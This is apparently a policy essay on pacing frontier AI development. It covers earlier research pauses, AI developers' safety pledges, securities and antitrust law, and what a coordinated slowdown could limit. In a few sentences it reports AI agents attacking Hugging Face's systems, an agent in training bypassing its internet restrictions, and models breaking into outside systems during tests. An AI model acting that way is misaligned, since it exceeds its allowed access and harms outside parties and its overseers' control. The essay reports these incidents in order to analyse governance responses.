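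The 60-day pause lasted a year because governments had not settled the conditions for such work. When the researchers ended it in January 2013, they said that colleagues should resume only where governments had settled them. Funders therefore decided which laboratories could resume, and those with American funding had to wait longer. Cheating would have been difficult because few laboratories had the necessary containment and the rivals in this small field all knew one another.

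In October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government announced a pause in its funding of new projects likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It only asked scientists who already had federal money for such work to pause voluntarily. The pause at first affected 21 projects, and NIH later exempted ten of them. It lasted until December 2017, when the government adopted a procedure for reviewing proposals. Outsiders could look up which projects had federal grants, but the pause did not cover work paid for with private or foreign money.

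AI developers differ from these biologists in two ways that make their promises harder to trust. They pay for their research from revenue and investment, so no common funder can cut them off. They can also profit from a secret advance without publishing it, by selling access to the model or using it for their own research.

### From an open letter to the developers' own pauses

In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. It called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The letter said that outsiders should be able to verify the pause, and that governments should impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, but no pause followed. Elon Musk, one of the signatories, had incorporated his AI company xAI in the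 month the letter was published. Most of the others had no such work to stop, whereas the members of Berg's committee had wanted to do the experiments that they asked colleagues to join them in giving up.

In its Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, Anthropic promised to hold back models whose dangers exceeded its safeguards, and to define its fourth safety level before it reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without defining the fourth level as fully as it had promised. An Anthropic spokesperson called the 2023 policy outdated and pointed to an October 2024 revision.

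Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer stop if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. A developer with close rivals has the most to lose by stopping alone, so the change fits the incentives of a race, but it removed the pledge in the situation where other developers would have needed to rely on it. The newsletter Tech Trenches reported that Anthropic offered in June to slow down if every rival did the same, and called the offer "a pledge that never has to be kept".

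Yet both OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some work later in the year without having promised to. OpenAI paused part of its reinforcement learning after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). On 20 September, an agent in a training run bypassed restrictions on its internet access, and OpenAI announced a much wider pause, which the Press Trust of India described in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). Anthropic's August pause also came after its models had broken into outside systems during tests, but Anthropic said that its delay of pretraining was not a response to any incident.

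| Pause | What stopped | What continued | Who decides the end | What outsiders could check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August | Reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, for two weeks; its largest planned run, until 28 August | Existing products | OpenAI | When the next model, GPT-6 Astra, came out (from 3 September) |
| OpenAI, from late September | Other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models | Public products, with a launch in early October | OpenAI, once confident of its added safeguards | That it did not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned |
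| Anthropic, August | Some cybersecurity evaluations and the riskier reinforcement learning tasks, for several weeks | Other training and products | Anthropic | A later statement in its prospectus |
| Anthropic, November to January | Pretraining of its next model | Smaller-scale research, safety work and model launches | Anthropic, once satisfied with safety and security | A statement in its prospectus, but not the start date |

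In all four cases, the company that stopped also decides when to start again. Customers cannot see training, and releases are only a rough guide to it. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists OpenAI's cancelled launch among the year's safety incidents. The cancellation shows that OpenAI gave up something of commercial value, but not whether it had stopped training.

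Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the nonprofit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the summer's changes of pace were a good first step, but he wanted "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Predictability matters to rivals because they can't plan their own pause around one that a company announces after it has begun and can end at any moment. Adler also said that companies needed to use the extra time for serious preventative controls, which still seemed to be missing.

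### Whether Anthropic's delay was real and costly

Outsiders cannot verify the delay, as Tech Trenches objected. Even if it was real, it may have changed Anthropic's plans very little. When StanislavKrym (2026) posted the announcement on the forum LessWrong, under the title *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, one reader suspected that Anthropic had just finished pretraining a set of models. If so, it would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway, and the "delay" would be the normal gap between two generations of models.

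Public model releases hardly slowed down. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the second essay, according to WPXI. Tech Trenches takes the rise as a sign that investors saw no cost in the delay, but concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the price is poor evidence either way.

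Amodei replies that six weeks is very substantial when rivals are so close. Global News' *Anthropic looks to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving itself, CEO says* reported that Anthropic had also postponed the full internal use of one frontier model and paused the general release of new ones. Amodei said the delay had freed people to work on security, and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Another LessWrong reader argued that Anthropic would not fake a pause now, because it would gain very little and risk the trust it had built up.

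However, the cost of a six-week delay is evidence of good faith only if Anthropic really delayed, because a false announcement would cost nothing unless somebody exposed it. The reply about cost therefore assumes the fact in dispute. It has more force for steps that outsiders can observe. Anthropic kept its Mythos model from general release between February and June, and customers could see that they had no access. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up much of a lead of several months. But a developer can still use an unreleased model for its own research, so withholding a release is the easiest kind of restraint to check but does the least to slow the race.

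Even if the six-week delay was real, it may have set progress back by less than six weeks, because a developer can use the idle machines for other research or for more reinforcement learning on existing models. How much progress Anthropic lost depends on how it used its machines, which it has not published.

### What the law adds to a public promise

The best outside evidence for the delay is Anthropic's S-1, the registration statement that an American company files before it sells shares to the public. Anthropic had legal reasons to make it accurate. According to the Reuters report in NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO*, the company disclosed in the filing that it had delayed pretraining a new frontier base model for more than a month to strengthen its safeguards against theft. It also warned that such pauses could reduce revenue and leave it behind competitors.

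Tech Trenches takes this to be the same delay that Amodei announced five weeks later. That is probably right, because both delays have the same length and security purpose, and Anthropic filed the S-1 just before the planned November start. However, Amodei also gave alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) as a reason, while the prospectus, as Reuters reported it, gave only security. Either way, Anthropic postponed a run it had not yet begun, so the headlines about halted training are misleading.

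Under section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, people who bought the shares can sue if the registration statement contained an untrue statement of a material fact, one that would matter to a reasonable investor. They don't have to prove the company meant to deceive them. The registration statement must be accurate on the day it takes effect, so if Anthropic had quietly dropped the delay before its shares went on sale in November, it would have had to correct the text.

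Section 11 compensates investors only for a fall below what they paid, up to the offering price. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, and they closed at $106.45 on 30 November, so at that price a buyer would have had no loss to recover. A secret early start to training might even have pleased investors, because the company would have been further ahead than they thought. A false pause most endangers the public and the developers that held back in response, and section 11 gives them no claim unless they also bought shares.

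Statements outside the prospectus, such as Amodei's essay, fall under the general ban on securities fraud. An investor who sues over one must show that the company knew it was false, or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the falsehood caused a loss. If Anthropic said it had delayed a run when it hadn't, that would be a false statement of fact. A plan to begin in January is a forecast, and a 1995 law shields listed companies' forecasts that come with adequate warnings. The same law generally keeps plaintiffs from obtaining internal documents until a judge has found their complaint strong enough to proceed, so they would need good evidence of a secret training run before they could search for more. That evidence would most likely have to come from an employee. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which enforces these laws, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money it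 collects in large cases.

Consumer law covers companies whether or not they sell shares to the public. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) Act forbids deceptive practices, which the FTC defines as claims or omissions likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that affects their choices. The FTC has often treated a broken promise as deception. In November 2011 it accused Facebook of breaking its privacy promises, and the company agreed to an order that became final in 2012. A $5 billion penalty came only in 2019, after the FTC alleged that Facebook had violated the order. A first offence under section 5 usually leads to an order rather than a fine, and consumers cannot sue under the Act themselves.

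To bring such a case over a pause, the FTC would have to show that the claim mattered to customers. It plausibly would to a business that chose Claude because of Anthropic's reputation for caution, but this is harder to show for a claim made in an essay addressed mainly to lawmakers.

Both bodies of law punish false statements, but neither obliges a company to continue a pause. Anthropic said it would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Only Anthropic judges whether it is satisfied, so it would be hard to prove that it had broken its word. A company that promised not to begin any pretraining run above a stated size before 15 January would take a much greater legal risk. That risk makes the promise more credible, but it also gives the company's lawyers a reason to advise against it.

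### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump and six companies (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia) signed the Accord, a joint promise that doesn't limit how fast anyone may develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the Accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign (Hindustan Times, *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

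Each company promised to set up four layers of control. It would monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and in use. An internal team would check that this monitoring works, an outside auditor or evaluator would check it independently, and a board committee would receive the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop common standards.

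Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Mondaq's *Trump’s AI Accord* explains that it is not legally binding, sets no penalties and gives no federal agency the job of supervising compliance. Kumari's *US AI accord* points out that it also doesn't name a common auditor or a single method of testing. Two companies could therefore each pass an audit without meeting the same standard. The text leaves open that governments may later turn its measures into law.

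An earlier set of promises, made to the White House, shows how such commitments can fade. In July 2023, OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies agreed with the Biden administration to test their models and share information about risks, and more companies joined later. After Trump won the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep to the commitments. Only some said they would, according to its article *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment. Declining to comment doesn't prove that a company stopped complying, and several companies had made progress on testing and security. But the commitments contained no explicit rules, so outsiders had trouble saying what would count as a breach.

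The Accord acquired dates on 3 December 2026, when administration officials met the signatories. CNA reported these milestones from the White House statement:

- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms its internal team, hires an external auditor and announces how it will put its controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum internal standards for those controls, and "will aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review its compliance.

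Outsiders can check some of this if the companies publish what they have done. For example, they can check whether a company has named an auditor by New Year's Eve, and a false claim to have hired one could lead to the same legal trouble as a false claim about a pause. But the published milestones leave open whether the auditor may look at training runs. If the auditor can't, a company could meet every date and its rivals still couldn't tell whether it had slowed down.

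## Making an agreement between competitors lawful

The developers could close this gap by promising one another to slow down and letting an outsider check that they do. In the United States, however, that promise could be illegal, because antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to hold back a product. An illegal pause is also harder to enforce. A court won't order a firm to honour an unlawful agreement, and a member that wants to leave can report the others to the Department of Justice (DOJ), which usually doesn't prosecute the first cartel member to confess.

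### What Section 1 forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws contracts, combinations and conspiracies in restraint of trade. The DOJ can prosecute offenders, and the FTC, state attorneys general and injured customers can bring civil cases. An executive who fixes prices or output with rivals risks up to ten years in prison. Customers who win receive three times their loss, and any one defendant may have to pay the whole sum.

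A court can find an agreement even if the firms signed nothing. In *Interstate Circuit* (1939), a cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, naming all eight in each letter, and asked them to impose the same restrictions on rival cinemas. Nobody proved that the distributors had discussed the plan among themselves. The Supreme Court held that it was enough that each knew the plan called for joint action and took part. But a firm may lawfully copy its rivals on its own initiative. In *Twombly* (2007), the Court threw out a complaint that described parallel behaviour by telephone companies without facts suggesting they had agreed on it.

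Once there is an agreement, courts usually apply one of two tests. Under the per se rule, they find the agreement illegal without examining its effects or motives. They reserve this rule for agreements that almost always harm customers, such as agreements to fix prices, divide markets or limit output. Under the rule of reason, the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can respond by showing that it also benefits competition, but they still lose if the plaintiff shows that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefit.

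A joint slowdown would probably look to a court like an output limit. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, advises that a safety rationale is unlikely to save an agreement whose sole purpose is to restrict production. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that courts sometimes apply the rule of reason to an arrangement they have little experience of, or to a product that couldn't exist without some agreement among rivals. The Supreme Court applied it in a 1984 case about American college football, whose governing body had limited how many games could be televised, because teams must agree on rules before they can play each other. The Court still struck down the limit because it cut output and raised prices. AI developers don't need one another to build a model, so their claim to the rule of reason would be weaker than the colleges' was.

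A safety defence is little more likely to succeed under the rule of reason. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. It argued that price competition would tempt engineers to cut corners and endanger the public. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without deciding whether the danger was real. The Court held that the rule of reason concerns only effects on competition, so a defendant can't win by arguing that competition itself does harm. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act, and that an industry with such an argument should take it to Congress.

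Developers could argue that safety is a competitive benefit because customers would get more reliable models and businesses that now distrust AI might start to buy it. This is a fair argument for joint testing, which improves the product, but a weak one for a pause, which delays it.

A pause carries more or less risk depending on its legal form. Felstead takes four forms from a 2023 proposal by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, under which developers would pause whenever a model fails tests for dangerous capabilities.

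| Form | What developers promise | Felstead's view of the risk under Section 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Nothing; each decides for itself under public pressure | Little, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | By contract with one another, to pause when any member's model fails | Considerable; courts would ordinarily condemn it outright |
| Mutual auditor | By separate contracts with one auditor, to pause when the auditor reports any developer's failure | Still an apparent output limit, but with some argument for the rule of reason |
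| Legal requirement | Nothing; a law or regulation orders the pause | None |

The third form is legally riskier than it looks, even though the contracts are separate, because each developer would sign knowing that its rivals were signing the same terms, much like the distributors in *Interstate Circuit*. The auditor could be liable too, at least in Europe, where the Commission fined the consultancy AC-Treuhand for helping to run cartels.

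### Three agreements on technology

Most antitrust cases concern prices, but a few concern agreements about how quickly or how well to develop a technology. In January 1969, DOJ sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over devices that reduce air pollution from cars. The companies had shared their patents on these devices since 1955. DOJ alleged that they had used this cooperation to avoid competing, by agreeing to install devices only on common dates and several times agreeing to postpone those dates. In 1964, for example, the companies told California they could not fit exhaust devices before the 1967 models. The state then approved devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers found they could equip their 1966 models.

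The companies settled without admitting anything, and a court approved the consent decree in October 1969. The decree barred them from agreeing to delay such devices and made them license their existing patents free of charge. The case shows that DOJ will challenge an agreement to delay research, but because it never reached trial, it leaves open how a court would judge one.

The European Commission went further in July 2021, when it fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Between 2009 and 2014, the two groups and Daimler had held technical meetings about AdBlue, a fluid that removes nitrogen oxides from diesel exhaust. They agreed on the sizes of AdBlue tanks and the distance a car should travel between refills, and each assured the others that it would not clean exhaust better than the law required. The Commission objected to their agreement not to compete on cleaning exhaust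 beyond the legal standard, which all three could meet. It did not accuse them of fixing prices. Daimler escaped a fine because it had reported the cartel. The Commission also told the companies which parts of their cooperation were acceptable, including a common design for the filler neck.

CECED, the European association of appliance makers, had more success with washing machines. Its members, who made nearly all the machines sold in the European Union, agreed to stop making and importing the least efficient types in stages. They notified the Commission, which cleared the agreement in a decision dated January 1999. The Commission found that the agreement restricted competition, since some buyers would no longer be able to buy the cheapest machines. But it calculated that a buyer would recover the price increase through lower electricity bills within 9 to 40 months, and that the benefits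 to society were more than seven times the added cost.

The washing-machine makers agreed on a minimum efficiency standard, so each could still build and advertise a more efficient machine than its rivals. The carmakers in effect agreed not to exceed a set standard. The CECED agreement was also more open, since the Commission could check its terms and expected savings before deciding.

A pause could resemble either kind, depending on its terms. A rule that nobody may train beyond a certain capability is a ceiling, while a rule that nobody may go further without passing specified safety tests has the form of a floor. OpenAI's proposed capability thresholds are closer to a floor. But efficient washing machines were already on sale when CECED banned the others, whereas if no developer can yet pass the safety tests, the floor stops everyone and works as a ceiling until one can.

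CECED is also an uncertain precedent. European law allows an agreement whose benefits outweigh its restrictions if buyers get a fair share of those benefits, while an American court would be reluctant to count cleaner air as a benefit. The Commission stopped taking notifications in 2004, so firms must now judge for themselves whether most agreements are lawful, with informal guidance at best. Other authorities can still investigate an agreement that serves a good cause, as Brazil's competition authority did with the soy traders' Soy Moratorium.

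### The subscribers' suit

*Buist v. Anthropic*, filed on 18 September 2026, is a first attempt to apply Section 1 to a slowdown in AI. *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown* (Levine, 2026) reports that the complaint's only claim is that Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google agreed to restrain the output and quality of their models. The four plaintiffs want triple damages and an injunction.

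Unusually for such a case, the plaintiffs say the companies made the agreement in public, through Amodei's essay of 12 September and his rivals' endorsements the same day. Hassabis connected the essay to a standards body he had proposed two months earlier. The complaint also alleges private contacts, including a working group that has met regularly since July. OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed on 15 September that his company had been working on AI risks with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA* reports that he compared this work with safety cooperation among airlines.

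The plaintiffs will struggle to show what the companies agreed to do if they rely only on the public statements, since nobody named a date or a speed and admitting evaluators doesn't limit output. *Interstate Circuit* helps them argue that a public invitation and several acceptances can make an agreement, but the film distributors in that case had also acted on the invitation they received. The later pauses also have other explanations, since OpenAI stopped training after its agents had escaped their restrictions. The working group's records could therefore matter more than the essay if they show that the companies discussed how fast to go.

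The plaintiffs must also show harm. Their subscriptions did not become more expensive, so they claim a "quality-adjusted overcharge", which means paying the same price for models that improve more slowly than they otherwise would have. Levine notes that the complaint concedes that an agreement made in September had not yet affected the products on sale, because development takes months. To calculate damages, a court would have to estimate how good the models would have been without the agreement. This problem is smaller for the injunction request, which requires only a threat of harm.

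According to Hindustan Times' *'Violates antitrust laws'*, the complaint treats the July letter as evidence of earlier coordination. This is one of the complaint's weaker points because the signatories asked the government to act, and since 1961 the Supreme Court has generally protected companies that lobby together for legislation, even when the legislation would restrain trade.

The court's reported rulings so far concern procedure. SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, which the plaintiffs opposed in late October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to separate the company from the suit (Mathur-Ashton, 2026). The parties are due to hold their first case conference on 23 December.

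Even a weak antitrust suit can discourage a pause, because the companies may have to hand over internal messages and will face the risk of triple damages until the suit ends. On 12 November, by contrast, nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta in a California state court to freeze the development of advanced AI, according to Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*. If a court ordered such a freeze, the companies would be following the order rather than an agreement with each other, so Section 1 would not be an obstacle.

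### What officials have said

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government for "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", as CBS News reported. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson objected that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging", meaning that the leading companies wanted protection from new competitors.

Stanley Woodward, who heads DOJ's antitrust division, was more open. On 17 September he said the administration was considering whether to update its guidance on cybersecurity to cover AI. He offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern and said none had asked for one. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had asked both Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption to allow a coordinated slowdown. The companies may have asked after Woodward spoke, or gone to other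 offices.

The guidance he meant is a joint 2014 DOJ and FTC statement that told companies they could share technical information about cyberattacks. As Mondaq points out, such a statement is a good model for sharing news of a dangerous flaw, but it doesn't settle whether rivals may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. No update is known to have appeared by early December.

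Two former officials also rejected an exemption. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said that existing laws could deal with dangerous products. Jonathan Kanter, who led DOJ's antitrust division in the same years, said that legitimate work on safety was already legal and that companies "do not need to coordinate" to make their products safe. Kanter's first point holds for joint testing and warnings about threats, but it does not extend to an agreed slowdown. His second point assumes that each company can be careful even when its rivals are not. Gan's model of three racing labs gives some reason to doubt this.

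The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts about an exemption in November. Most opposed a special exemption, as the officials did, but many favoured agency guidance or a letter on a specific plan. One objected even to agencies weighing safety against lost competition, citing the engineers' case and arguing that people could then seek the same treatment for other social goals.

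### Six routes to a lawful pause

Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers can lawfully do more safety work together than the dispute over a waiver suggests. They have much less legal room to agree on a pause. The six routes below run roughly from the weakest legal protection to the strongest.

#### Independent decisions

Each developer may slow down for its own reasons, even if it hopes that others will follow, and several could pause at once this way without an agreement. A developer can also publish what it has stopped and admit embedded evaluators, which requires no coordination with competitors, as Holland & Knight notes. But it can't safely bargain with competitors over the terms of a pause. In 2006 the FTC acted against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe how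 its only rival could help end a price war. The rival had not accepted, but the FTC treated the invitation alone as unfair competition. Anthropic's June offer to slow down if every rival did the same carries some of this risk, although it concerned safety rather than prices.

#### A business review letter

Companies can describe a plan to DOJ before they carry it out and ask whether it would sue. A favourable letter states only what DOJ intends at present. It doesn't bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs, so subscribers could still sue, although a judge might find DOJ's reasoning persuasive. The process can also be too slow for a pause that must begin soon, though DOJ can move quickly when it wants to. During the pandemic, it committed to answering urgent health requests within seven days.

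DOJ could write such a letter about a pause, but it has little existing guidance to base it on. Felstead notes that the agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Under those guidelines, the agencies presumed that a joint research project was lawful if at least three independent rival efforts remained outside it. A pause among all the leading developers would leave no rival effort of comparable strength outside the agreement.

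#### The National Cooperative Research and Production Act

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, first passed in 1984 and widened in 1993, protects joint research ventures. Courts must judge them under the rule of reason, and members that notify the government of their venture pay only single damages if they lose an antitrust suit. Felstead thinks the Act would probably cover developers that design safety tests together or exchange technical benchmarks.

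A pause probably falls outside the Act. The Act excludes agreements that restrict how members market or provide their products, which Felstead reads as ruling out output limits. It also excludes agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, with a narrow exception to protect confidential information. This second exclusion is even closer to a pause on training. A standards body can claim protection under a 2004 amendment, but the companies that take part in it cannot.

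Felstead proposes that Congress amend the Act to allow pauses that respond to a specific danger, provided that the process is transparent, limited in time and open to review. A pause would still have to satisfy the rule of reason. Because of the ruling in the engineers' case, Congress would need to say that courts may count safety as a benefit. Otherwise, a pause might fail even under this more lenient test.

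#### A voluntary agreement under the Defense Production Act

Approval from officials is no defence by itself. In the 1930s, oil companies bought surplus petrol to support its price, and later argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court ruled in *Socony-Vacuum* (1940) that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had laid down a formal procedure and they hadn't used it. AI developers who promised at a White House meeting to slow down would be in the same position.

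Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among companies if the President finds a direct threat to national defence. The Attorney General must first find, after consulting the FTC's chair, that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. Officials attend the meetings and keep records, and the agreement expires within five years unless the government renews it. Companies that act within the agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones, and against breach-of-contract claims. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency used Section 708 to let companies coordinate supplies of medical equipment.

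That agreement, like the Act generally, was meant to increase supply, whereas a pause would restrict it. An administration that wanted a pause could argue that it would protect critical infrastructure, which the Act includes in national defence, and point out that OpenAI's models have already attacked another company's systems. A court might disagree. This is the developers' strongest route that needs no new law, but it depends on a President who has promised never to "stifle" AI.

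#### State action

In 1940 California required its raisin growers to hand over most of their crop to state-controlled pools and let them sell only 30 percent through ordinary channels. The state grew almost all American raisins, so this was in effect a national production quota. The Supreme Court upheld it in *Parker v. Brown* (1943) because the Sherman Act restrains private firms, not states.

A state can shield an agreement between competitors from antitrust law only if it clearly adopts the restriction as its own policy and supervises how the firms apply it, with officials who can reject their decisions. In 2015 the US Supreme Court denied immunity to North Carolina's dental board, most of whose members were practising dentists, after it had driven cheaper teeth-whitening services out of business. A pause would therefore need public officials to set or approve its terms, because official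 status alone would not protect a committee of developers.

On those conditions, California could protect an agreed pause from the Sherman Act. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta all have their headquarters there. But Congress could override the state's law, and the developers could challenge it as a burden on interstate commerce or move their training elsewhere.

#### A federal statute

Congress can authorise an agreed pause or order one. An order is simpler, because developers that obey a law don't need to agree on anything. Amodei's mandatory waiting period would be an order, as were the steel quotas that the European Commission imposed on producers in the 1980s. If Congress prefers to let the companies negotiate, what they may do depends on the wording of the exemption. The Law Reform Institute has drafted a bill, modelled on a 2015 exemption for cybersecurity, that would let developers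 exchange "information or assistance" to reduce the risks of frontier models. That wording would protect a warning about a dangerous capability and most of the conversations for which Amodei wanted a waiver, but it would be hard to read as permission for developers to agree to pause training.

Congress also has to set the limits itself or give officials clear standards. In 1933 it let industries write codes of fair competition that were exempt from antitrust law. The cotton mills' code restricted machinery to two 40-hour shifts a week, which limited the use of equipment much as a cap on compute would. In 1935 the Supreme Court struck down the whole scheme in a case about the poultry code, partly because Congress had handed over its lawmaking power with hardly any guidance on how to use it.

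### Whether an exemption would protect the leaders

Ferguson's objection has supporters outside the administration. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption a ruse. Lawmakers and some smaller technology companies fear the exemption would strengthen the largest firms, according to PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver*.

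This fear has a good historical basis. In the early 1980s, American makers of steel pipe for electrical wiring faced competition from plastic pipe. They paid for new members to join a fire-safety association and vote down a proposal to approve plastic pipe at its annual meeting. A jury found that the steel pipe makers had restrained trade, and the Supreme Court let the verdict stand in 1988. Developers that write the safety tests for AI could likewise choose tests that their own methods pass easily.

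A pause and a barrier to entry affect newcomers differently. If the exemption covers only training runs above a certain size, the leaders would stop while smaller companies continued to catch up, which would narrow the lead. A licence that only the leaders could afford would protect them much better, and it would need no antitrust exemption. Congress could also limit abuse of the exemption by excluding agreements on prices and customers, publishing the terms and setting an early expiry date. The Law Reform Institute's draft would let DOJ and the FTC ask a court to stop anticompetitive conduct even where the exemption applied.

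This reply becomes weaker once the smaller companies reach the size limit. Letting them pass it would undo the pause, but holding them to it would mean the law prevents anyone from overtaking the leaders. Meanwhile, the leaders can keep selling their existing models and signing long contracts with customers. A few months of this would probably do a newcomer little lasting harm, but several years could decide which companies lead the market. The longer Congress allowed the pause to run, the more reason it would therefore have to insist on independent control of the limit.

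## Choosing what to limit and when the limit starts

Whoever sets a limit must first decide what it applies to. Members of an agreement usually shift their effort to whatever is left unrestricted, so they can all comply and still compete in another way. How much this matters depends on how good a substitute they find.

### Battleships, cruisers and halibut

In February 1922 the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy signed the Washington Naval Treaty. It allowed Britain and the United States 525,000 tons each of battleships and battlecruisers, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. With a few exceptions, the five countries could not start building new ones for ten years. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers. It limited each cruiser, a smaller and faster type of ship, to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, but did not limit how many a navy could build.

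The navies soon built their cruisers to the maximum size and competed on how many they had. A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed because Britain and the United States could not agree on cruisers, and in 1929 Congress authorised fifteen more. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 capped the total cruiser tonnage of the three largest navies, with a separate allowance for cruisers with guns larger than 6.1 inches. Japan had almost used up that allowance, so it built four large cruisers with fifteen 6.1-inch guns each. After leaving the treaties, it replaced those guns with 8-inch ones.

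Still, cruisers could not replace battleships. The three largest navies scrapped or cancelled dozens of capital ships, so the 1922 treaty reduced the most expensive part of the naval race even though some of the effort shifted to other types of ship.

In the Pacific halibut fishery, the United States and Canada limited the total catch through a joint commission, which closed the season once the boats had landed that total. No boat had its own quota, so each crew tried to catch as much as it could before the closure. Canada capped its fleet at 435 licences in 1979, but owners added crew and gear, and the season off British Columbia shrank from 65 days in 1980 to six in 1990. Off Alaska, the season soon shrank to a few openings of about a day each. The race to fish largely ended when each licence holder received an individual quota, in Canada in 1991 and in Alaska in 1995, and seasons then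 lasted most of the year.

During the race, crews also switched to circle hooks, which roughly doubled the catch from the same length of line. This shortened the season but hardly affected the total catch, which the commission had capped. If it had limited the number of hooks instead, the catch could have doubled within the rules.

AI developers would respond in similar ways. If they shared one yearly allowance of training compute, each would want to train before the others used it up, so each needs its own quota. A limit on compute is like a limit on hooks, because better methods let a developer get more capability from the same compute. A limit on capability is closer to a limit on the number of fish caught, but capability is much harder to measure.

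### Six quantities compared

| What the agreement limits | What it slows | How to measure it | What developers could do instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute per training run | The largest single models | Count the arithmetic operations in each run | Do more reinforcement learning in separate runs; let models reason for longer; improve algorithms |
| Total R&D compute | Training and experiments | Meter the data centres and classify each job | Label research as customer service; improve algorithms |
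| Research share of compute | Research relative to serving customers | As above, plus each developer's total | Buy more machines, so that the same share buys more research |
| Pretraining start date | New base models | Check the job records of large clusters | Improve existing models; run small experiments; plan a bigger run |
| Wait before internal use | The use of each new model to build the next | Record when training ended and who used the model | Use the previous model, or an unfinished version of the new one |
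| Capability level | Progress in whatever the tests cover | Run tests, or measure how well the model predicts text | Improve abilities outside the tests; store up chips and methods |

Several governments already use compute per run as a threshold. Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* traces the idea to President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump later revoked. The order required developers to report runs of more than 10²⁶ operations. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk. Developers that exceed these thresholds must meet extra duties, but they may still train models of any size. A ceiling would give developers a much stronger reason to split their work into smaller runs, so the rule would have to add up all the runs that contribute to one model.

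Limiting total R&D compute leaves fewer gaps, because it covers experiments and reinforcement learning as well as pretraining. But it depends on correctly classifying each job as R&D or customer use. A model writing research code uses the same kind of machine and much the same computation as one answering a customer. The limit would have to count a developer's own use of its models as research, or the developer could shift research from training to internal use.

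A limit on the share of compute used for research has a simpler flaw. If a developer halves that share from 66 to 33 percent while its total compute grows fourfold, its research compute still doubles. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* avoids this with an extreme version of the limit, in which a temporary pause could require companies to use all their compute for inference (running finished models), leaving none for research. Because a developer can also run models for its own use, the rule has to count only inference for outside customers.

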